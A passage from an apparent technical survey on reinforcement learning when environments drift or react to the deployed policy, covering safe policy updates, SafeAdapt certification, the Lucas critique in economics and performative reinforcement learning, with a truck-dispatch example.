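| 2 | 6.4% | 15.3% | 40.2% | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 11.9% | 38.6% | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.19 |

SPIN stayed close to its 5 per cent target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds. Sources of error include the finite record and the method's reuse of test data in later tests, which it does to save data.

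The stationary test did worst when change was slowest. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster change makes the returns more variable, which widens the confidence intervals, so the test approves fewer updates. Under slow change the intervals are narrow, and the test approves policies that are about to become worse. In a stationary environment, SPIN gained less than the stationary test because it allows for a trend that isn't there. In the diabetes simulator, which can break the smoothness assumption, the two methods gained about the same, but only SPIN kept violations near the target.

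SPIN's assurance is relative because it compares two policies and does not check either against a fixed minimum. If both roads deteriorate by 0.20, an update can pass the test and still fall far below the robust floor.

### When past actions cause the change

The third assumption is that the environment does not react to the policy. Suppose again that the main road's on-time rate is 0.96 − 0.3x, where x is the share of the fleet that uses it, and that nothing drifts. A year of weekly records at x = 0.2 shows a constant rate of 0.90. SPIN therefore forecasts 0.90 for the policy that sends every truck by the main road, with a lower bound of about 0.87. This is above the old mix's upper bound of about 0.83, so the update passes the test. After the update, the fleet's on-time rate is 0.66, whereas the old mix would have kept it at 0.82.

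Reweighting the records shows how one more truck would do on a road that carries a fifth of the fleet, not how the road would perform if it carried the whole fleet. The comparison is also uneven, because the current policy's record includes the environment's reaction to that policy, while the candidate's estimate leaves out the reaction to the candidate.

In later work on evaluating policies from past data, Chandak and other colleagues drop this assumption and allow past actions to cause the change. They assume instead that the environment may change but the way it changes stays the same. For the fleet, next month's road conditions could then depend on how many trucks use the road this month, as long as that dependence is stable.

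Such a method needs variation in the records. If the dispatcher had switched between shares of 0.1 and 0.3 from week to week, the main road's rate would have been 0.93 in some weeks and 0.87 in others. A line through these two points gives a rate of 0.66 at x = 1, so an evaluation that allows for the effect would reject the update. The records cannot confirm, however, that the relationship stays linear beyond 0.3.

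### Certifying the policy's actions

A forecast is uncertain because it depends on future dynamics. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids forecasting by certifying only that the policy will not take certain forbidden actions. It requires a list of state-action pairs that could lead directly to an unsafe state. Engineers can often write this list without knowing the full dynamics. For example, a depot might forbid trucks over 20 tonnes from crossing an old bridge.

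A policy counts as safe if its most likely action is permitted in every state where some action is forbidden. Training needs a smooth substitute for this yes-or-no condition, so Anisimov and colleagues use the total probability of the permitted actions. If a state has n permitted actions and their total probability exceeds n/(n + 1), the most likely action must be permitted. If it were forbidden, it would be at least as likely as each permitted action, so the permitted actions could total at most n/(n + 1). With three permitted actions, the threshold is 0.75.

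The algorithm then looks for the largest box around the original network's parameters in which every setting meets this condition. It checks a whole box at once by computing lower and upper bounds on each value in the network. These bounds become looser in deeper networks, which makes the certified box smaller. After each later training step, the algorithm clips any parameter that has left the box back to the edge. The designer can train with any gradient-based method, and the policy after each clipped step is safe in the certified sense.

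Anisimov and colleagues tested this on Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. They trained an agent on one layout and then on another with the holes in different places, ten times for each method. Agents trained with all three methods reached the new goal every time. On the old layout, the agent trained without constraints chose a safe action in 88 per cent of the dangerous states, and 10 per cent of its episodes were safe. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered for the old task, raised these figures to 94 and 60 per cent. SafeAdapt kept both at 100 per cent. On larger grids, SafeAdapt also stayed safe on the old layout, but its reward on the new layout dropped modestly at 8 by 8.

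The certificate covers only the old task. Its list of forbidden actions describes the old layout, so the experiment offers no guarantee about the holes in the new one. If a flood reduces the bridge's limit from 20 tonnes to 15, every policy in the box may still send an 18-tonne truck across. Anisimov and colleagues do not guarantee that any policy in the box does well on either task. The proof also assumes finitely many states and actions, a safe starting policy and an agent that always takes its most likely action.

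Because the certificate covers only actions, not their results, it stays valid when the environment reacts, as long as the list of forbidden actions is still correct. For example, other drivers may crowd the main road in response, but the fleet's overweight trucks still won't cross the bridge.

A designer can also limit risk while the policy runs. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, mix the learned action with one from a fixed fallback controller:

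executed action = (1 − λ) · learned action + λ · safe action

The executed action is a blend of the learned action and a fallback controller's action, and the fallback's weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches a dangerous state. The blend also reduces exploration, since the variance of the executed action is (1 − λ)² times that of the learned one, or a quarter at λ = 0.5. The method worked in simulations and on a physical cart that balances a pole, but it limits exploration where the safety margin is small, which may be where a change in the dynamics matters most. If the dynamics drift, the fallback controller may also stop being safe.

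### Correcting observations and knowing when to stop

Some deployed policies fail because their inputs change while the environment stays the same. In *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments*, Ada, Martius and colleagues (2025) study an agent whose sensors are off by an unknown amount that stays constant within each episode. For example, an industrial robot's joints may need recalibrating every day. Their framework, FORL, estimates the true state before the policy acts and leaves the policy unchanged.

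At each step, FORL estimates where the agent is by combining candidates from two models. One, a forecasting model already trained on many other time series, predicts the next offsets from past ones, which become known only at intervals. The other, trained on the original data, infers from recent movements where the agent could be. For example, an agent in a maze that moves north three steps and then hits a wall must have started three steps south of some wall, whatever its sensors report. Ada and colleagues report that FORL consistently beat competing methods on standard offline tasks with offsets taken from real time series.

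FORL can correct for offsets that did not appear in training, including abrupt ones. But it assumes that the transition kernel stays the same and that the offsets do not depend on the agent's actions. It could correct for a depot clock that is wrong by a different amount each day, but not for a road that has become slower. It also has no guarantee like SPIN's.

In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study imitation learning, where an agent copies an expert. They let the dynamics change arbitrarily and allow the agent to stop partway through a task. The agent has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the training environment, but only of the expert's states in the changed one. For example, a car company might have full records from its own vehicles in one city but only dashcam footage from another.

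The SeqRejectron algorithm keeps every policy that agrees with the expert's recorded actions. It deploys one and uses a few of the others as validators. The agent continues while all the validators would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. The policies agree wherever the records determine what the expert would do, so disagreement is a sign that the agent has reached a situation the records don't cover.

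The number of validators needed does not depend on the length of the task or the number of candidate policies. Suppose we draw K + 1 policies at random from the same distribution and call one the challenger and the rest validators. On any recorded trajectory, the challenger deviates from the deployed policy before every validator with probability at most 1/(K + 1), because each draw is equally likely to be first. A result from game theory then gives a single random method of choosing validators that works against every possible challenger, including the expert. For a miss rate of 5 per cent, 20 validators are enough.

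Goel and colleagues guarantee that the agent rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the changed environment it does almost as well as the expert until it stops. For deterministic policies, the number of recordings needed grows as log|Π| / ε², where |Π| is the number of candidate policies and ε is the permitted shortfall. For a task of H steps, a method that checks each step separately would need about H² times as many.

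The guarantee does not limit how often the agent stops in the changed environment, and it counts no costs after stopping. It therefore suits tasks with a safe way to stop, such as driving, where the car can pull over. The agent also needs recordings of the expert in the changed environment, so the expert must have handled the change before the agent meets it. If the environment reacts to the agent, recordings of the expert may not show what the agent will face.

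### Pessimism when gravity keeps changing

Ni and colleagues' argument implies that the most pessimistic learners should adapt worst. In *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026) trained eight algorithms on four simulated robots for 8 million steps and redrew the strength of gravity every 20,000 steps. The two most pessimistic algorithms, SAC-N and TQC, collapsed. SAC-N keeps ten separate estimates of each action's value and uses the lowest, and TQC discards the highest part of its estimated range of returns.

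The table compares them with SAC, the standard algorithm from earlier tests, and REDQ, which also keeps several estimates but uses the lowest of a few chosen at random. The figures are final returns averaged over five training runs. The changing-gravity scores are averaged over forty gravity settings, so the two conditions are only roughly comparable.

| Algorithm | HalfCheetah, fixed gravity | HalfCheetah, changing gravity | Ant, fixed gravity | Ant, changing gravity |
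|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 13,795 | 4,610 | 12,000 | 3,912 |
| REDQ | 19,387 | 4,825 | 14,827 | 3,939 |
| SAC-N | 19,133 | 351 | 12,039 | −191 |
| TQC | 11,263 | −766 | 538 | −2,183 |

SAC-N shows the effect of changing gravity more clearly than TQC does. With fixed gravity, SAC-N matched SAC on Ant and REDQ on HalfCheetah, but with changing gravity it fell far behind both. TQC was already weak on Ant with fixed gravity, so the change cannot explain all of its failure there.

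Gravity varied from a thousandth to a thousand times its normal strength, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so two thirds of the draws were more than ten times weaker or stronger than normal. No walking policy could do well in many of these settings. A broader follow-up varied the robots' mass, inertia and joint damping, but included only four of the algorithms. BAC, which is designed to learn more from its past successes, had the best average rank among them. The follow-up left out SAC-N and TQC, the two that had collapsed, so it could not show whether they would also fail when something other than gravity changes.

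Zhang and colleagues caution that the cause of the collapse cannot be identified from returns alone, but they isolated one possible mechanism in a separate experiment. On a simulated bus line with random traffic and passenger numbers, they changed only the learning target, using the average of ten value estimates instead of the lowest. The average error of the value estimates went from −673 to +16, and returns improved in all three runs. Pessimism therefore made the agent undervalue its options in this noisy environment, though the environment was not drifting as in the gravity test.

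In both experiments, the agents learned while interacting rather than being trained offline and then deployed, and they used pessimism to avoid overestimating values. The gravity scores measure how well the final policy performs across all forty settings, not how quickly the agent recovers after each change.

### Learning from old data after the environment has changed

After deployment, a designer usually has both old records and new observations, and can learn from the new observations alone or pool the two.

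Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs*, use an optimistic algorithm, which needs an upper bound on the value of each action. The algorithm computes one bound from the new data alone and another from the old and new data together, adding an allowance to the second for how far the old environment may differ from the new. If the allowance is large enough, both bounds are valid, so the agent can use the smaller one.

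Suppose the dispatcher has records of 10,000 main-road trips from last year with an on-time rate of 0.90, and knows that the rate has changed by at most 0.05 since then. Before any new trips, the old records give an upper bound of 0.96 on the current rate, including a margin of 0.01 for sampling error. Without them, the rate could be as high as 1. After 100 new trips with an on-time rate of 0.70, the new data alone give an upper bound of about 0.80, while the pooled data still give about 0.96. The dispatcher now uses only the new data.

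The method depends on the limit of 0.05. Suppose instead that last year's records come from a bad winter, when the main road's rate was 0.70, and that it has since recovered to 0.90. With the same limit, the old records give an upper bound of 0.76, which is below the side road's 0.80. The agent therefore never tries the main road and never collects the data that would correct the bound. For as long as the policy runs, each truck's chance of arriving on time is 0.10 lower than it would be on the main road. An optimistic method can thus keep choosing the worse road, as a pessimistic one can, if it makes a wrong assumption about the old data.

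Wu and colleagues argue that a limit of this kind is unavoidable. They cite a result for bandits, the simplest decision problems, showing that no method without some prior knowledge of the bias can be guaranteed to beat learning from new data alone. They also offer a version that chooses among possible limits when the designer does not know the right one.

*Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (Zhang and Sinclair, 2026) applies a similar approach to larger problems, in which the transition kernel is a weighted combination of known components. The algorithm also keeps one estimate from new data and one from all the data, and uses the more reliable one. In synthetic simulations, it did much better than a purely online method when the shift was small and no worse when it was large. Old data with poor coverage of the possible actions could still help, but only if the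 shift was small relative to the coverage.

Zhang and Sinclair also question pessimism in the offline phase. Pessimistic methods concentrate on data about policies that looked good in the old environment, but the best policy in the new one may be quite different. Their analysis and simulations suggest that the old data are more useful when the designer uses them to learn as much as possible about the kernel. This applies only when online learning follows. There is still reason for caution when a policy must perform well on its first day, with no chance to learn.

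### Each update is a new policy

SPIN's assurance applies to one update at a time. If α is 5 per cent and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten updates makes the policy worse can be as high as 40 per cent. Each update that passes becomes the current policy for the next comparison, so a mistake lowers the standard for later updates.

Reaction adds a problem that a stricter α cannot fix. Each update deploys a policy that is new to the environment, and the environment may react in a way that appears in no record. The limits in offline-to-online learning have the same weakness. To allow for the main road's reaction at any share of the fleet, the dispatcher's limit would have to be 0.24. With an old rate of 0.90, that allows any rate up to 1, so the old records give no information about how good the main road might be.

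Smaller updates reduce the damage. If the dispatcher raises the main road's share from 0.2 to 0.3 instead of 1, its rate falls to 0.87, and the fleet's overall rate stays at about 0.82. The main road's rate is then 0.03 below the 0.90 predicted from the records, which is a warning. It would take about a thousand trips on that road to show that the shortfall is not chance, or a little over three weeks at 300 trips a week.

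However, a drift of 0.01 a week would cause about the same fall in three weeks. To tell drift from reaction, the dispatcher can switch between shares of 0.2 and 0.3 in random order from week to week. Drift lowers the road's rate at both shares, while reaction lowers it only at the higher one. This works if the road's rate responds within the week. If other drivers take months to change their routes, the effect of the larger share carries over into the weeks with the smaller one, and the reaction looks like drift.

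## The Lucas critique of models fitted before a policy change

A year of records collected while one share of the fleet used the main road cannot show how the road will perform when a different share uses it. Macroeconomists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they used statistical models of whole economies to advise governments on taxes and interest rates. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that such a model can forecast the next few quarters well and still give no useful information about the effects of a different policy. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

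### The argument

The standard model had the form

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as output and prices. The outside influences x(t) include the government's choices, such as tax rates, and ε(t) is a random shock. The parameters θ describe how households and firms behave, for example how much of any extra income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data, inserted the planned values of x and simulated the result.

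This procedure works only if θ stays the same whichever policy the government chooses. But θ comes from people's decision rules, and people base their decisions partly on forecasts of future prices, taxes and incomes. If the government changes the way it sets x, people have reason to change their forecasts and therefore their decisions, which changes θ. Lucas therefore writes the model as two equations:

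x(t) = G(y(t), λ, η(t))

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ(λ), ε(t))

The parameters λ describe the policy rule, and η(t) is a random departure from it. A change in λ alters both θ and the path of x, but the standard procedure captures only the effect on x. The change in θ is a reaction because the policy causes it. Parameters can also shift for other reasons that Lucas notes, such as new technology, and those shifts are drift.

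The Lucas critique applies even when θ is known exactly before the policy change, because the change alters θ. More data from the earlier period would therefore not help.

Forecasters already refitted their equations often, made little use of data from before 1947 and corrected their forecasts for recent errors. Cooley and Prescott had formalised this practice by letting θ take a random step each period. The best forecast then gives old observations little weight, much as a sliding window does. Lucas accepts that this works over short periods. But the random steps accumulate over long periods, so the uncertainty of a policy simulation grows without limit. The method also treats every step as random, even though some are responses to policy.

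### Consumption and investment

Lucas works through three examples. In the first, households spend a fixed share of their permanent income, which is roughly the long-run average they expect to earn. If income has fluctuated in a stable way, their best forecast of permanent income is a weighted average of current and past incomes, so an economist will find that consumption closely follows such an average.

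Suppose the government announces a permanent annual supplement to income. Households that believe the announcement immediately raise their spending by the full amount. The fitted equation predicts a gradual rise, because the supplement enters the average only as the years pass. If each past year counts 0.6 times as much as the year after it, and the annual discount factor is 0.95, the predicted rise is 43 per cent of the actual rise in the first year, 66 per cent in the second and 79 per cent in the third. The error eventually disappears if the supplement is constant, but if it grows at a steady rate, the ratio of the predicted rise to the actual rise generally settles at a value other than 1.

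The second example is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Hall and Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by implicitly assuming that firms regard every tax change as permanent. But a government that wants to stimulate investment in a recession offers a temporary credit, so that firms will buy sooner.

The size of the difference follows from the cost of using a machine for a year, which is the purchase price plus interest, minus the worn machine's value at the end. Lucas uses an interest rate of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent. Suppose a new machine costs 100 and the credit is 10 per cent.

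| Credit this year | Credit expected next year | Cost of using the machine for a year |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 114 − 85 = 29.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 102.6 − 76.5 = 26.1 |
| Yes | No | 102.6 − 85 = 17.6 |
| No | Yes | 114 − 76.5 = 37.5 |

A permanent credit lowers the cost by 2.9. If firms expect the credit to alternate from year to year, switching it on lowers the cost from 37.5 to 17.6, or by 19.9. The effect on the amount of equipment firms want is proportional to the drop in cost, so it is about seven times as large as with a permanent credit. Lucas puts the ratio at about 4.5 for a credit that stays off for five years on average and on for one. In this case, a model that ignores expectations greatly underestimates the policy's effect.

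### The Phillips curve

The third example is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output to be high and unemployment low when inflation is high. In the 1970s many economists took it to mean that governments could get permanently higher output by accepting higher inflation.

Lucas explains the pattern with sellers who see the price of their own product but not the general price level. When a seller's price rises unexpectedly, demand for that product may have risen, which makes it worth producing more. Or all prices may have risen, which does not. The seller attributes part of the surprise to each cause. Averaged over all sellers, the result is

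output gap = b · w · (inflation − expected inflation)

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its trend, and b measures how strongly sellers respond when they think their own product has become relatively dearer. The weight w is the share of a surprise that they attribute to their own market:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general price level.

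Suppose b is 1 and the two variances are equal, so w is 0.5. Inflation has averaged 2 per cent, and nobody could foresee its variations around that average. An economist who fits a line to these years will find

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

The line predicts that 6 per cent inflation will raise output by 2 per cent, so the government adopts a policy that produces that inflation.

| Situation | Inflation | Expected inflation | Predicted output gap | Actual output gap |
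|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year under the old policy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Year of unexpected inflation under the old policy | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First year of the new policy, unannounced | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Later years, once people expect 6 per cent | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Unexpected return to the old policy | 2 | 6 | 0 | −2 |

The gain lasts only until people expect the higher rate. The slope can also change. If the new policy doubles the standard deviation of inflation surprises, σ² quadruples, w falls to 0.2, and each point of unexpected inflation raises output by only 0.2 per cent.

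Adding past inflation to the equation does not solve the problem. If 0.6 of any departure from average inflation carries over into the next year, the fitted equation will have a coefficient of 0.5 on this year's inflation and −0.3 on last year's. Economists took the sum, here 0.2, as the lasting gain from each point of permanent inflation, but the true lasting gain is still zero.

Lucas argues that a government cannot count on benefiting before expectations adjust, because some reactions are immediate. For example, when people know that an income tax surcharge is temporary, they immediately spend a larger share of their after-tax income. He adds that policymakers rarely consider the later harms, such as the loss of output in the last row of the table.

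Lucas also argues that, even with a better model, economists can hope to predict the reaction to a new rule only if people understand it. If a government changes course through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern only gradually, and economists have no stable relationship to estimate. He therefore recommends comparing announced rules, though he does not claim that rules always produce better results than case-by-case decisions.

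### Autonomous relationships

Lucas says that earlier economists, including Marschak and Tinbergen, had anticipated most of his criticisms. The central idea was by then more than thirty years old. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, asks when a relationship found in data will still hold after a change elsewhere in the economy. He calls this property autonomy, a term he takes from a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch.

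His example is a car on a flat, dry road. A driver who tests it can find an accurate relationship between the position of the accelerator pedal and the car's top speed, which is enough to drive the car at a chosen speed. But the relationship may fail as soon as any working part changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold, because they describe parts of the mechanism regardless of what happens to the rest.

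Haavelmo measures a relationship's autonomy by the share of the economy's plausible structures in which it holds. A relationship derived by combining several others is never more autonomous than they are, and is usually less so, because it depends on all of them.

The fleet's on-time rate of 0.90 is a combined relationship of this kind. It follows from the road's response, 0.96 − 0.3x, and the dispatcher's rule, x = 0.2. When the dispatcher changes the rule, the on-time rate changes even though the road's response stays the same. Economists call the combined relationship a reduced form and the relationships that produce it structural.

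Haavelmo also explains why this problem doesn't show up in the records. He distinguishes a factor's potential influence, how much the outcome would change if the factor changed, from its factual influence, how much of the variation in a particular dataset it accounts for. The fleet's share has a large potential influence on the main road, but no factual influence in a year when the share never changed. An economist who drops such factors gets a simpler equation that fits equally well, but when one of them changes, the relationship appears to break.

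After 1976, economists addressed this problem by modelling people's preferences and the available technology, assuming that neither changes with policy, and working out people's best decisions under each policy. Macroeconomists do this with dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent households, firms and governments that plan ahead under random shocks. In the consumption example, an economist who assumes that people spend a fixed share of permanent income can calculate their response to any supplement they understand. For the main road, the equivalent would be a model of its capacity and of how other drivers choose routes.

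### Do the deeper parameters stay fixed?

Haavelmo had already warned that autonomy is relative, because any set of relationships may follow from a more basic set. The road's response of 0.96 − 0.3x is more structural than the figure of 0.90, but it may hold only while other drivers keep their present habits.

Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, calls the record of the structural approach "at best, mixed". He writes that economic data have yielded few stable structural parameters, and that many economists do not find the estimates credible. Part of the difficulty is identification, because many different structures can produce the same data. To distinguish between them, an economist has to assume something about the structure, for example that a certain variable affects supply but not demand.

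Christopher Sims rejected many of these assumptions as "incredible". He favoured vector autoregressions, which predict each variable from the past values of all the variables and rely much less on theory. Heckman considers them better at describing data but harder to interpret. Sims also argued that most policy changes are not changes of regime. A central bank that raises interest rates by half a point is usually following a pattern people already know, so people's decision rules don't change and a model fitted to the past remains usable. In the Phillips curve example, the fitted line is correct for a year of 4 per cent inflation under the old policy.

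Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon used the Lucas critique against its own remedy. The remedy assumes that people regard the policy rule as permanent until the government replaces it. If governments do replace rules, people have reason to expect this, and their behaviour under the old rule will already reflect the chance of a new one.

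Researchers who have tested the critique disagree about how much it matters in practice. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, examined every article in the Social Science Citation Index that cited the 1976 paper and found virtually no evidence to support the critique. They also tested whether the relationship for British money demand stayed constant when the behaviour of its explanatory variables changed, and they conclude that this test, like many similar ones, refutes the critique for the relationship in question. Lindé (2001) disputes that inference. He simulated economies in which the critique holds by construction and found that such tests often fail to detect it in samples of realistic length.

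Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested models with and without explicit expectations. To look for a change in policy, they fitted a rule for US interest rates to data up to the third quarter of 1979, when the Federal Reserve changed its procedures. The rule's typical error was 0.77 percentage points in those years and 1.85 in the following years up to 1997. Formal tests gave weaker evidence of a change, since one detected a break in 1979 but another did not.

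Estrella and Fuhrer then compared two kinds of equation for inflation and output. The backward-looking equations, which use only past values, explained 81 per cent of the variation in inflation and 90 per cent of the variation in output. The forward-looking equations, derived by assuming that people make the best decisions they can, explained essentially none, although Estrella and Fuhrer note that this measure does not suit their method of estimation well. Some forward-looking models also appeared less stable across changes in policy.

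A structural model can fail in this way if it misdescribes what people want or how they form expectations. Estrella and Fuhrer add that a model stable through past changes may still fail under a larger change, so their results do not show that backward-looking models are safe for evaluating new policies.

### A benchmark with unseen policy rules

Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tests the same problem on neural networks. A world model predicts the next state of an environment so that an agent can plan with it. Xu generated data from eight simulated economies, trained several kinds of model on data from one policy rule, and measured their errors under a different rule. An error of 1 equals one standard deviation of a variable's normal variation.

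Each model was then retrained on the same amount of data, this time generated by the DSGE model under many policies and unusually large shocks. The table shows errors under the new rule for a linear model and a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

| Economy and new rule | Linear, old-rule data | Linear, varied data | Transformer, old-rule data | Transformer, varied data |
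|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, higher public spending | 0.690 | 0.021 | 2.913 | 0.297 |
| Job-search economy, higher unemployment benefit | 5.681 | 0.020 | 4.230 | 0.146 |
| Economy with new firms, lower cost of entry | 18.882 | 0.028 | 15.114 | 0.297 |
| Economy with slow-changing prices, stronger response to inflation | 0.210 | 0.055 | 0.194 | 0.140 |
| European Central Bank model with 230 variables, stronger response to inflation | 0.174 | 0.025 | 0.156 | 0.251 |

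In the basic economy, errors under the old rule were only about 0.004 to 0.08, so a good fit did not predict the later failure. In the first three rows, and in a fourth economy with a new carbon tax, the new policy moves the economy into a different range of states. The varied data cut the errors in these four by factors of about 9 to 670. In the last two rows, the new rule keeps the economy near states in the models' training data. Errors there are already small, and the varied data made the transformer worse on the 230-variable model. The large errors therefore seem to come mainly from unfamiliar states, which is a narrower problem than a change in people's decision rules.

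The benchmark's design also favours the structural approach, because the same DSGE model generates the varied training data and defines the correct answers. If a real economy differed from the DSGE model, networks trained on the generated data would learn the wrong response. The varied data covered the policies used in the test, so the networks did not have to extrapolate to a new rule. Xu acknowledges both limits and has not yet compared these data with equally varied data from a non-structural source. The results cover only predictions one period ahead.

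In the basic economy, approximating the structure was not enough to outperform a simple neural network trained on data from the old policy rule when shocks were five times the normal size. A linear approximation of the DSGE model had an error of 0.80, compared with 0.37 for the network.

### What an error band measures

A designer who builds an uncertainty set from records made under one policy has the same problem as the economist with the fitted Phillips curve. Suppose random shocks make the line miss by about 0.3 points in a typical year, so the economist puts a band of 0.6 points on either side. Once expected inflation rises from 2 to 6 per cent, the line is wrong by 2 points every year, which is the slope of 0.5 times the 4-point rise. This error depends on how far the new policy departs from the old one, so more records from the old policy would not reduce it.

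The spread of the errors can also change with the policy. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) simulated an economy in which the central bank changes its rule by about as much as the Federal Reserve did. The model can reproduce the fall in the volatility of US inflation and output. An error band fitted under the earlier rule would therefore have been too wide for the later one, and a change in the opposite direction would have made it too narrow.

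As Sims argued, the old band remains useful for policies within the range people are used to. If the fleet's share has long varied between 0.1 and 0.3 and other drivers have adapted to that pattern, a dispatcher can choose 0.25 with some confidence.

Trials outside that range may still mislead, because people may respond differently to a trial than to a permanent policy. Suppose the dispatcher sends every truck by the main road on a few randomly chosen mornings. Other drivers cannot anticipate these mornings, so the road is crowded and the on-time rate is 0.66. If the fleet did this every day, other drivers might learn to avoid the road, and its rate might settle at 0.85. The permanent policy would then beat the old mix's 0.82, even though it did much worse in the trials. The dispatcher needs the rate each policy would produce once other drivers had adjusted to it, which an environment map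 describes.

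## Reinforcement learning when the environment depends on the policy

An environment map gives the rewards r_π and transition kernel P_π that result from deploying each policy π, so each policy has its own MDP, M(π). For the fleet, a policy is the share x of trucks sent on the main road. The map gives an on-time rate of 0.96 − 0.3x on the main road and 0.80 on the side road.

The idea reached reinforcement learning from work on prediction, although Lucas's parameters θ(λ) had already described how an economy depends on policy. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, in which deploying a model changes the data it has to predict. For example, drivers who read a traffic forecast may choose other routes, so the traffic differs from the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues studied repeatedly refitting the model to the new data and redeploying it, which under certain conditions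 settles on a model that fits the data its own deployment produces.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) extended the framework to sequential decisions. Its examples are recommender systems that change how users behave and self-driving cars that affect pedestrians and other drivers in the same way. The sequential case is harder because a change in the transition kernel also changes which sequences of states the agent can bring about.

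### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π, π′) be the value of following policy π in the environment that policy π′ produces. Mandal and colleagues define two solutions:

- A policy π is performatively stable if it maximises V(·, π), the value of each policy in the environment that π produces.
- A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), the value of each policy in its own environment.

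The fleet's overall on-time rate at share x is

x(0.96 − 0.3x) + 0.80(1 − x) = 0.80 + 0.16x − 0.3x²

A mix of the two roads is stable only if the roads are equally good, since otherwise the dispatcher would move trucks to the better one. The roads are equally good at x = 0.533, where both rates and the overall rate are 0.80. The overall rate is highest at x = 0.267, at 0.821. The old mix of 0.2 gives 0.820, so moving to the stable mix makes the fleet less punctual.

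The two solutions differ because an extra truck on the main road slows the others. That truck gains 0.16 − 0.3x over the side road, but it lowers the rate for the trucks already there, a combined loss of 0.3x. A dispatcher who takes the road's rate as given counts only the gain, so they keep adding trucks until the main road has no advantage.

Mandal and colleagues give an even smaller example, with one state and two actions, a and b. If the policy plays a with probability θ, the rewards are 1/2 − εθ for a and 1/2 + εθ for b, with ε below 1/4. Always playing b is stable and earns 1/2 per step, but playing a with probability 1/4 earns 1/2 + ε/8. Action a is the worse choice whenever the policy uses it, but using it raises the reward for b.

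### Retraining after every deployment

Retraining means finding the best policy for the environment that the last deployment produced. The dispatcher who replanned from fresh snapshots did this, and the fleet's on-time rate alternated between 0.66 and 0.80 without reaching the stable mix.

A penalty on extreme policies can stop the swings. Suppose the dispatcher subtracts 0.2x² from the predicted on-time rate before choosing x. If the last share was x, the best next share is

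(0.96 − 0.3x − 0.80) / 0.4 = 0.4 − 0.75x

or 0 if this is negative. Each round reverses the error and shrinks it by a quarter. The table starts both versions with the whole fleet on the main road.

| Deployment | Share, no penalty | On-time rate | Share, with penalty | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.660 | 1 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.660 | 0.400 | 0.816 |
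| 4 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.813 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.660 | 0.325 | 0.820 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.156 | 0.818 |
| Long run | Alternates | 0.660 and 0.800 | 0.229 | 0.821 |

The factor of 0.75 is the road's sensitivity (0.3) divided by the penalty's curvature (0.4). With a penalty of 0.1x², the factor would be 1.5, and the share would end up alternating between 0 and 0.8.

The final share of 0.229 is close to the optimum only because of the numbers in this example. The penalty happens to discourage use of the main road, which the dispatcher should be using less anyway. A penalty that treats the roads alike, such as 0.1x² + 0.1(1 − x)², has the same curvature and gives the same speed of convergence, but the share settles at x = 0.514, where the on-time rate is 0.803.

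### When retraining converges

Mandal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, d(s, a), which is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The value of the policy is the sum of d(s, a) · r(s, a), and dividing each d(s, a) by the total for its state recovers the policy. The total for each state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it, and that flow depends on the kernel.

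They make two assumptions. The environment must change smoothly, so that for any two occupancy measures d and d′

‖r_d − r_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_r · ‖d − d′‖₂ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_p · ‖d − d′‖₂

where ‖·‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared differences. The constants ε_r and ε_p are the sensitivities of the rewards and the kernel. The learner must also subtract a penalty of (λ/2) · ‖d‖₂² in each round of retraining, with

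λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S · ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴

where S is the number of states. Retraining then converges to the stable policy of the penalised problem, and the distance to it shrinks geometrically. With λ at twice the threshold and γ = 0.9, about 31 rounds bring the occupancy measure within 0.01.

The proof uses occupancy measures because any mixture of two optimal ones is also optimal, which need not be true of policies. A fixed-point theorem then shows that a stable solution exists, provided the environment changes smoothly. Convergence is harder to prove because the balance conditions change whenever the kernel does, so each round searches a different set of occupancy measures. Mandal and colleagues therefore turn to the dual problem, which has one variable per state and allows the same range of values in every round. They show that each retraining brings these variables closer to their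 stable values, and the quadratic penalty lets them extend this result to the occupancy measures.

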